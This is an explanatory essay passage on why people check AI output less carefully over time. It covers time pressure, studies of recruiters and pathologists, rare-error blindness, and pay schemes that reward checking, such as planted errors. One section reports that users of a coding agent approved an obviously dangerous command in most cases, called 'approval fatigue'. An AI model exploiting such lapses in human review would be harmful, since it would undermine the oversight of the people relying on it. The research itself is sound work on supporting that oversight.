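| Random mix | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

With early advice, the timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, but people worked almost twice as fast and their score fell by only three points. At these speeds, someone under time pressure would earn about 22 marks and lose about 7.6 in 20 minutes with early advice, compared with about 17 earned and 5.2 lost with late advice. Early advice is therefore better unless a lost mark does more than about twice as much harm as an earned mark does good.

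An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues had less clear results. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. With early advice, overreliance was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were gone, which the cost-benefit model doesn't predict. A habit formed under a deadline may therefore reduce checking later, even when there is plenty of time.

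In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. The effect of the first period depended on the task, but people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider.

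This looks like the opposite of Rastogi and colleagues' result, where more time led people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers. One explanation that fits both is that people in a hurry stay close to whichever answer came first, which was the AI's in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments and their own in Cao and colleagues'.

### Pathologists with a countdown

Experts also give an AI's answer more weight when they are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

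| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on their own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Rosbach and colleagues cite the argument that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational, so a weight of nearly one half on the AI's answer isn't evidence of bias. The experts also made larger errors under time pressure when they worked alone, which is a good reason to rely more on the AI when rushed.

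But the AI's advice could mislead them. Some genetic tests need samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the AI changed an expert's judgement about whether a sample met that threshold. It turned 29 wrong judgements into right ones and 38 right judgements into wrong ones. The 38 harmful changes were 7% of all 560 judgements made with AI. This percentage can't be compared with the overreliance rates above, because the 560 judgements include cases where the AI was right.

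Nineteen of the harmful changes happened with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but the errors varied so much that the difference is weak evidence of an effect.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported these data in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They note that time pressure in practice comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a backlog can spend less time on easy slides and more on difficult ones, which is the better strategy under the deadline model, but the study's countdown prevented this.

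### Three remedies and what they cost

Researchers have varied when people see advice, how often they see it and how long they have to consider it. The advice in these experiments was a label, a number or a puzzle answer. A language model's draft takes longer to read and may include arguments for its conclusion, so the effects could differ.

In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure accepted 44% of bad recommendations when they answered first and 59% when they saw the advice first. Answering first took a third more time and had no clear effect on the score. The benefit seems to depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among people who tended to rely too much on the AI, but only slowed the others down.

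People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may also reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared reading medical images before and after seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite it for the concern that experts pay less attention to an AI's recommendation after forming their own. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this is more likely when people have little time to reconsider.

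Answering first is also slow when the task is long. It adds seconds to a puzzle, but for the 90-minute company brief it would mean doing the whole job by hand before opening the AI's draft. A quicker option might be to write down a rough expectation first, such as whether each company's profit should have risen or fallen.

Without timers, people given a random mix of early, late and no advice overrelied on early advice more than people who always got early advice, perhaps because it was scarcer for them. With timers, this difference disappeared, and overreliance across the whole mix was lower than with early advice alone (44% compared with 59%).

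Withholding advice at random also withholds good advice, and people who never saw advice scored only 51% under time pressure. A better approach is to show advice only when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Noti and Chen in which this approach improved predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. It requires good estimates of both the AI's accuracy and the person's.

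In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave some people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Others had about 18 seconds for every case.

| Time per case | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| More when the AI was unsure | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More when the AI was unsure, with its confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 43.8% | 61.9% |

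Giving people extra time only for the AI's doubtful answers, with no other change, barely helped them catch errors. It also made them more sceptical of confident answers. They agreed with 84% of these, compared with 88% in the group with equal time for every answer, and rejected about 14% of the confident answers that were right. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the uneven timing made the AI seem worse than it was.

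Adding a label with the AI's confidence helped people reject more of its wrong low-confidence answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of the extra time, because no group saw the label with equal time for every case. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The published figures imply that the AI gave wrong low-confidence answers in about a quarter of cases, so the improvement there should have raised overall accuracy by almost two points. The shortfall suggests that people lost most of the gain on other cases, although differences this small could be due to chance.

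## Why people check less as AI gets better

An improvement in an AI can leave more errors in the finished work. If its error rate falls from just above break-even to just below, people stop checking, and the errors that a perfect check would have caught stay in.

The table again uses the original example, in which a perfect check and a repair take 10 minutes each and a wrong answer loses 600 minutes.

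| Error rate | Best choice | Answers with an escaped error | Expected total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | check | 0% | 10.5 |
| 2% | check | 0% | 10.2 |
| 1.6% | use unchecked | 1.6% | 9.6 |
| 1% | use unchecked | 1.0% | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | use unchecked | 0.1% | 0.6 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1.6%, the person stops checking, and the number of escaped errors in 1,000 answers rises from zero to 16. The person is still better off, losing 9,600 minutes to those errors compared with 10,500 minutes at the 5% rate (10,000 on checks and 500 on repairs). As the AI improves further, escaped errors fall again.

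A better AI can therefore lead to more escaped errors but a lower total cost. The total cost never rises for a person who knows the error rate and bears all the losses. If they keep the same checking plan, they have either fewer errors to repair or fewer losses, and they change the plan only if that saves even more.

Whether escaped errors rise, and how sharply, depends on the check. The imperfect check described earlier finds 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers. If the AI gets 5% of answers wrong, 1.5% of answers have an error that escapes this check. If the AI gets 3.7% wrong, just below the rate at which this check is worthwhile, people stop checking and all 3.7% escape. In the search model, people shorten their checks gradually, so escaped errors stay level and then fall.

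A better AI can leave people worse off if their trust grows faster than the AI improves. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but a person believes it has fallen to 1.5% and stops checking. The time they lose on average rises from 10.5 minutes to 18. But evidence that people check less when AI is better doesn't by itself show that they are making a mistake.

### A recruiter with an AI's score

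*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a recruiter who decides whether to interview a job candidate. A candidate is good with probability p, and the AI gives each one a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low. The AI's precision, a, measures how strong this tendency is. At a = 1 the scores are random, and as a grows they approach 1 for every good candidate and 0 for every bad one.

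After seeing the score, the recruiter believes that the candidate is good with probability

P = s^(a−1) p / [s^(a−1) p + (1 − s)^(a−1) (1 − p)]

The recruiter can act on this belief or make an effort to find out the truth. A right decision is worth 1, and the effort costs C, which is less than one half. If P is 95%, following the AI is right 95% of the time, so effort would raise the chance of a right decision by only 5 percentage points. Effort is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. This is the break-even rule applied to each candidate's chance of being misjudged.

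Dell'Acqua proves that a more precise AI can lead to less accurate decisions, in three steps:

1. If the scores are random, they don't change the recruiter's belief. As long as p lies between C and 1 − C, the recruiter makes an effort every time and is always right.
2. If the scores are perfect, the recruiter follows them without effort and is also always right.
3. In between, some scores are extreme enough for the recruiter to follow them without effort, and a few of those scores are wrong.

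Accuracy is 100% at both ends of the range of AI quality and lower in between, so it has to fall at some point as the AI improves. The table applies the formulas to a case where half the candidates are good and a right decision is worth ten times the effort.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions on which the recruiter makes an effort | Wrong decisions | Effort and errors combined (% of a right decision's value) |
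|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 6.5 |
| 94% | 20% | 1.1% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

In the last two columns, as in the break-even example, wrong decisions rise and then fall, while the combined cost falls throughout. The rise is small. Replacing a 75% accurate AI with an 85% accurate one adds 0.6 wrong decisions per 100 but cuts effort by more than a third.

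Dell'Acqua also proves that people who underestimate the AI make more accurate decisions, because they put effort into assessing candidates whom others would accept without checking. In the model, effort always reveals the truth, so extra effort can't make a decision less accurate. But the extra effort can outweigh the benefit of preventing errors, and a recruiter with a correct view of the AI would not make it.

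### What the recruiters did

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and picked the candidates with strong maths skills. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adults who had taken a maths test, so he knew which candidates had strong maths skills. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

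He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it would be. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning the right answer after each. The main results come from the other 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus his estimate of that AI's effect.

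| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks to open parts of the application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed it more often than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent 11 seconds less on each application, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference in clicks could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that recruiters with the less accurate AI looked at more of each application.

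Some of the extra time doesn't fit the model, in which people make the most effort when they have no help. Recruiters with the 75% AI took 50% longer than recruiters with no AI. Perhaps comparing a doubtful recommendation with one's own opinion takes extra time.

### Was the better AI the worse choice?

Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may work best together when the AI is lower quality, but the evidence is weak. Recruiters with the 75% AI made one more correct decision per 100 than those with the 85% AI, and a gap at least that big would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from the better AI lowering accuracy by about 4 points to raising it by 2. On the measure weighted by confidence, the gap is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures.

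Under the model, the effect would probably be hard to detect even if it is real. The 0.6-point effect in the worked example is much too small to detect with 162 recruiters, the number left after Dell'Acqua excluded those who failed an attention check.

The recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. They overruled about a quarter of its recommendations, and more of those changes did harm than good. The 75% accurate AI did about as well alone as with a recruiter. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, therefore suggests taking recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one, instead of looking for ways to keep them alert.

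This criticism challenges the main assumption of Dell'Acqua's model, that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the truth. The recruiters in the experiment were right 72% of the time without AI, less often than either AI. When recruiters are usually less accurate than the AI, more effort helps only if they can tell which of its answers to overrule. They may be better able to do that in actual hiring, for example because they have met the candidate. Dell'Acqua's argument applies best to such cases, but the experiment didn't include them.

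Collins also points out that the two AIs came with different descriptions. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that this wording mattered more than the percentages. Recruiters can't have learned much about the difference from practice, because on eight applications the better AI would give, on average, less than one more right answer than the other. Collins doubts that a new experiment would find the gap in accuracy again, but he thinks the gap in time is more likely to reappear.

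In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the high-quality AI did about two points better than those with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Ethan Mollick wrote in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, that they made worse decisions, and the study has become better known for that claim than for what it found.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the 85% AI is the better choice for an employer. Giving recruiters the 75% AI instead would produce one more correct decision for every 19 minutes of extra work. Following the 85% AI without any recruiter would produce about ten more correct decisions with no work.

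Older work on alarms supports a weaker version of Dell'Acqua's conclusion. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then looks at the data and decides whether the alert is right. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms, but the analysis shows that this threshold isn't the best one for the machine and the person together. Designers can act on this finding without making the machine less accurate.

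### How often a supervisor should look

Engineers asked how much checking is enough long before AI could write. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) considers a supervisor who checks an automatic process from time to time and resets the controls after each check. His method compares the value of the information from another check with the cost of making it. As the process drifts, the information from the last check becomes less accurate, so the value of checking again grows until it exceeds the cost.

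If the expected loss per minute from out-of-date settings grows at a constant rate after each check, the best time between checks follows the same square-root rule as the best number of steps between checks on an agent.

People sometimes check too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly changing signal and penalized them for each look at the signal and for inaccurate predictions. One of the participants' consistent mistakes was to avoid long gaps between looks, even when a long gap was the best choice.

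The psychologist Neville Moray used the idea of optimal sampling to question the term "complacency", which researchers and accident investigators apply to operators who fail to notice that a machine has gone wrong. If a machine rarely fails, the best plan is to check it rarely, and even someone who follows that plan perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, an investigator has to work out how often the operator should have checked the machine and show that they checked it less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that using the term blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

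Bagheri and Jamieson tried to apply this standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulator where one of several tasks was automated, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they improved with time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency would not produce such an improvement. In their model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This conflicts with the break-even rule, so an investigator's choice of model can affect whether they judge an operator complacent.

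Having other work to do also affects how much people check. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The model of checking under a deadline also predicts this.

People sometimes check less than optimal sampling would justify. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* gives the example of a self-driving car that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, so its driver has to grab the wheel about once in 100 days. Watching the car feels pointless, the driver's attention and skills fade, and after a couple of months the car crashes. A crash does so much harm that watching is still worthwhile under the break-even rule, but people can't stay alert for something that almost never happens.

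### Missing errors because they are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In visual search experiments, people look through many images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. Training doesn't remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists and airport security staff among those affected.

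Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be at work:

- People get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes this as a habit of response that accounts for some of the misses.
- They want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the misses in moving displays to this and not to giving up early.
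- Their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% and 50% of displays held a target, with 60 participants, and name this as the main cause.

People can be right to want stronger evidence of an error before they question an AI's answer. If the AI almost never makes mistakes, a figure that looks slightly odd is probably correct, and questioning every such figure would waste time. Mind wandering can't be justified this way, and people may not notice it happening.

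This effect further reduces the value of checking, which already falls as errors become rarer. The table assumes that a check takes 10 minutes and never rejects a correct answer. The detection rates are illustrative and follow a smooth curve through Wolfe and colleagues' two results, 93% at an error rate of 50% and 70% at 1%.

| Error rate | Errors found | Gain from checking (minutes) | Gain if the checker still found 93% (minutes) |
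|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 39.3 | 44.9 |
| 5% | 79% | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| 2% | 74% | −1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 70% | −5.9 | −4.5 |

Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.8% for someone who always finds 93% of errors, and at about 2.3% for someone who gets worse at finding errors as they become rarer. The second person should stop checking sooner, and more errors escape when they stop. People who don't know about this effect will keep checking after it stops being worthwhile and will feel safer than they are.

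But a checker who kept looking would still let fewer errors through as the AI improved, though the drop would be smaller than the drop in the AI's own errors. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed a target in 3.5% of all images when targets were common (7% of 50%) and in 0.3% when they were rare (30% of 1%). Missed targets became about 12 times rarer, while targets themselves became 50 times rarer.

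The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms. Rewards can help too, though with a downside, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), a target's frequency affected performance more than the reward for finding it.

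Most of these experiments used pictures. The percentages may be different for memos or computer programs, where errors may be easier or harder to overlook.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give it more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

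Growing trust is only one possible reason experienced users more often let the agent act without approval. The product asked for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that some users may have been changing the settings to what they had always wanted. Users who disliked the agent's work may also have quit long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users among those who reached it.

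Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That can be a better use of their time if they step in at the right moments, but it doesn't work for irreversible actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still approved actions one by one accepted 97% of permission requests. A perfect checker would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This fits the break-even rule, since a plan is more likely to need changing than a single command, and checking it once covers many later steps.

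An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence that people weren't reading the requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent, and at one point in each session replaced the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

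The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check, and that check became the default for many users in August 2026.

Fifty harmless requests in a row are not enough evidence to stop reading them. Suppose reading a request takes 10 seconds and approving a dangerous one would destroy 600 minutes of work. If the reader always recognises danger, reading is worthwhile when more than one request in 3,600 is dangerous. By the rule of thumb for audits, the reader would have to read about 10,800 requests in a row and find them all harmless to be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. After fifty, the reader can be 95% confident only that the rate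 is below about 6%.

Inattention makes reading less worthwhile, though. If people spend the same 10 seconds but catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, reading is worthwhile only when more than about one command in 490 is dangerous. At a 5% detection rate, that threshold rises to one in 180. A user who knows they have stopped reading carefully may be right to turn the requests off, provided something else catches the dangerous commands.

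## Paying people to check when errors are rare

Someone who checks answers for an employer may gain nothing from catching an error unless the employer rewards it. The employer usually can't see how carefully the checker has read a document, so it has to base pay on something it can see, such as whether the final answer was right.

Suppose an employer pays a worker a bonus for each correct answer. A check takes effort that the worker values at $1, and it catches 80% of errors. Checking earns the worker an extra bonus only when the AI is wrong and the check finds the error. If the AI is wrong with probability q, this happens with probability 0.8q, so the worker gains from checking only if the bonus is more than $1/(0.8q). In general, the bonus must be more than k/(dq), where k is the value of the worker's effort and d is the share of errors the check catches. This is the break-even rule from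 the worker's side, with the bonus in place of the loss.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus per correct answer | A check is worth its $1 if an error loses more than | The employer gains by paying the bonus if an error loses more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12.50 | $153 |
| 1% | $125 | $125 | $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1.56 million |

At an error rate of 1%, a worker who checks earns an average of $124.75 per answer for $1 of effort. The employer pays nearly all of that money for answers the AI got right by itself. Paying this much makes sense only when a much larger loss is at stake, and the loss needed to justify the payment rises a hundredfold each time the error rate falls tenfold (last column).

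Fining the worker $125 for each wrong answer would motivate them just as well, but only if they had $125 per answer to lose. The employer can recover some of the bonus by lowering basic pay, but only until basic pay reaches zero.

### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they predict that even when people and AI together would produce the best results, a firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it.

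The example above can produce all three. The table assumes that an escaped error loses $20,000 and that repairs are free.

| AI's error rate | Pay per answer | Average loss from escaped errors, with checks | Total with checks | Total without checks or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $200 | $225 | $1,000 |
| 2% | $62 | $80 | $142 | $400 |
| 1% | $125 | $40 | $165 | $200 |
| 0.5% | $250 | $20 | $270 | $100 |
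| 0.1% | $1,250 | $4 | $1,254 | $20 |

An employer using an AI with a 2% error rate would turn down one with a 1% error rate, because the total cost would rise from $142 to $165 per answer. The employer would wait for an AI with an error rate below about 0.7%, and then stop paying for checks. If the employer could see the checker's effort and pay $1 for each check, the total cost per answer would be $81 at a 2% error rate and $41 at 1%, so the employer would always want the better AI.

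In Dell'Acqua's recruiter model, a less accurate AI is also sometimes the better choice. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reached a similar result earlier, showing that a firm that wants a person to make an effort tends to invest less in making its AI reliable.

A firm can also lower the cost of motivating checks by making them faster or easier, without choosing a worse AI. Cachon points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that does this will improve results. In the formula, halving the effort a check takes halves the bonus.

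It helps even more if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose 100 answers contain one error on average. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, getting people to check them all costs $12,475. If ten recognisable answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the rest are always right, getting people to check just those ten costs $122.50 and catches as many errors.

In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model another way AI can make careful work expensive to motivate. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to a firm. Careful work takes $10 of effort and always succeeds, while careless work takes $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. To make the extra $4 of effort worthwhile for the worker, the firm has to pay $20 for success (4/0.2), which leaves it $80. Paying $6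 for careless work would leave it only $74 on average.

Now suppose AI lowers the worker's cost of effort to $9 for careful work and $2 for careless work. The firm would have to pay $35 for careful work, leaving it $65, so it does better to pay $2 for careless work and keep $78. The worker's gain falls from $10 to zero, and the firm earns $2 less than before AI. Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt AI on their own initiative even when, as here, it leaves both sides worse off.

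These models assume that people work carefully only for money, which isn't true of everyone. Participants in the first maze experiments checked the AI's suggestions without any bonus for being right. In a 2002 field experiment, Nagin and colleagues varied how closely an employer monitored its staff (as summarised by Innovation Growth Lab). Many employees shirked more when monitoring fell, but a substantial share didn't, and the difference was linked to how well employees felt the employer treated them.

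### Why a cleverer bonus isn't enough

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved two results about pay that depends only on whether the final answers are right. The first covers linear pay, where each correct answer adds the same amount. If a worker cares only about average pay, the cost of keeping their effort above any fixed level grows at least in proportion to 1/q.

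Spot checks save money on audits but don't lower the average payment. If the employer with the 1% error rate audits one answer in 20, it has to pay $2,500 for each audited answer that is correct, which still averages about $125 per answer.

The second result covers any rule that pays more for more correct answers, including rules based on total accuracy or on agreement with other workers. For the same kind of worker, average pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/q) as the error rate q falls. The minimum pay therefore has no upper limit, but it rises slowly. It triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while pay that is linear in 1/q rises a hundredfold.

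The proof applies to a single pay rule that has to keep working as the AI improves. An employer who can redesign the rule for each AI has more options. Suppose the employer pays one bonus per batch of 100 answers, only if all 100 are right. At an error rate of 1%, a worker who checks everything has an 82% chance of earning the bonus, and one who checks nothing has a 37% chance. A bonus of $221 is then enough to make checking worthwhile, and average pay is $1.81 per answer instead of $124.75.

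If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the batch size stays the same, average pay rises to $13 per answer. At 0.01%, it is back to about $125. Larger batches would keep average pay down, but the employer has to find out whether every answer in the batch is right. At $1.81 per answer, a worker who checks all 100 answers also has an 18% chance of earning nothing.

### Bonuses for independent decisions

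Another approach is to reward a visible sign of effort. People accept the AI's answer too often because solving a problem themselves takes effort, so Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for solving it alone and getting it right. The bias disappears when the bonus, multiplied by the person's chance of being right, equals the effort of solving the problem. If solving takes 90 minutes and the person is right 90% of the time, the bonus should be worth 100 minutes of their time.

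Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. People usually did better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten and about equally well on the rest.

The researchers divided participants equally among three pay schemes, each worth at most £1.80:

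- No bonus: 6p for each correct answer.
- Bonus on every image: 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the person had solved it alone.
- Targeted bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p if the person had solved it alone and the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
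| Correct where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to solve alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. With the targeted bonus, they accepted 10% of answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't.

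The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but the gain was only one percentage point. Their weighted test seems to treat the data as if they came from thousands of people. In a standard test with 60 people per group, an effect of the size they report would arise by chance more than half the time. Even the seven-point gain on images where people usually do better could be due to chance.

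People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct images in five minutes for them, compared with 16 for people without a bonus and 17 for people with a bonus on every image.

Some people collected the bonus by choosing to solve the problem alone and then entering the AI's answer. The figures in the table overstate how often this happened, because someone who did solve the problem would often get the same answer as the AI. But several participants said they chose to solve images just for the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. Paying for other signs of effort, such as time spent or tests run, could have the same problem. Most programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did extra checks, but many of those checks could not have found the defect.

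### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant errors in the AI's output and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. These planted errors are meant to reward attention, whereas Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used one to measure it.

If the employer plants errors in a share ρ of answers, checking an answer earns the bonus with probability ρd. The bonus therefore has to be at least

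k/(ρd)

With 5% of answers planted, this is 1/(0.05 × 0.8), or $25. The formula doesn't include the AI's own error rate, so $25 is enough whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

The average cost is also low. A worker who checks every answer earns a $25 bonus on 4% of them, an average of $1 per answer, which just covers the effort of checking. Paying for correct answers is expensive because a worker who never checks still earns nearly all the bonuses, whereas with planted errors that worker earns none.

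Planting errors raises the cost of checking to $1.05 per real answer, because one check in 20 goes to an answer the employer already knows. Making the errors costs extra, and before anyone uses the work, the employer has to remove the fifth of them that the worker will miss.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of people labelling data for a survey and a protein study. It cost about 80% less for the survey and 70% less for the protein study than other methods that gave equally precise estimates. The simulated workers responded to pay as the model assumes, so the results can't show how real workers would respond.

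In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. Bob has no reason to count if Ann pays him a fixed wage, and if she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights, then pay Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights and for reporting no mismatch on the others.

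Ann's rule matters when a checker only has to say whether an AI's answer is right. If the only reward were $25 for each planted error flagged, the checker would do best by flagging everything. Suppose instead that the employer plants errors in 5% of answers and that checking always reveals them. The employer could pay $20 for flagging a planted error and $1.05 for passing an answer without one. Flagging everything or passing everything would then earn about $1 per answer, while checking would earn about $2, with the extra $1 covering the effort of checking. The employer would also have to review flagged answers that had no planted error, to avoid penalising the checker for finding a real one.

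### Making planted errors hard to spot

The employer has to know the right answer wherever it plants an error. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to create such errors. One is to change correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. The other is to reuse old AI errors that people have already corrected. These look natural because they are real, but the employer needs enough of them.

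The size of a planted error matters too. A careful worker may reasonably accept a figure that is only slightly wrong, and anyone can spot a wildly wrong one without checking. A planted error can be easier to correct than a real one, as long as it takes as much work to find.

If workers can recognise planted errors at a glance, they can collect the bonus without checking the other answers. Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious. Only 2.6% of the remaining answers then contain planted errors, so checking one earns the worker 51 cents on average but takes $1 of effort, and the worker stops checking. The bonus would have to rise from $25 to almost $49 to cover that effort.

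Rahman notes that contracts like this are vulnerable to collusion. If the person planting the errors tells the checker where they are, neither has to do any real checking. If the employer reuses planted errors, workers could also share lists of them.

### False bombs at the airport

Airports have long used planted errors. Their X-ray machines add false images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of some passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Officers find out immediately whether the threat was false. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score too low, and some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores.

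Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these false images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who found more of the images were also more likely to stop testers trying to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Performance on planted targets can therefore predict performance on real ones. The study doesn't show whether planting made officers more careful, because it had no comparison group without false images.

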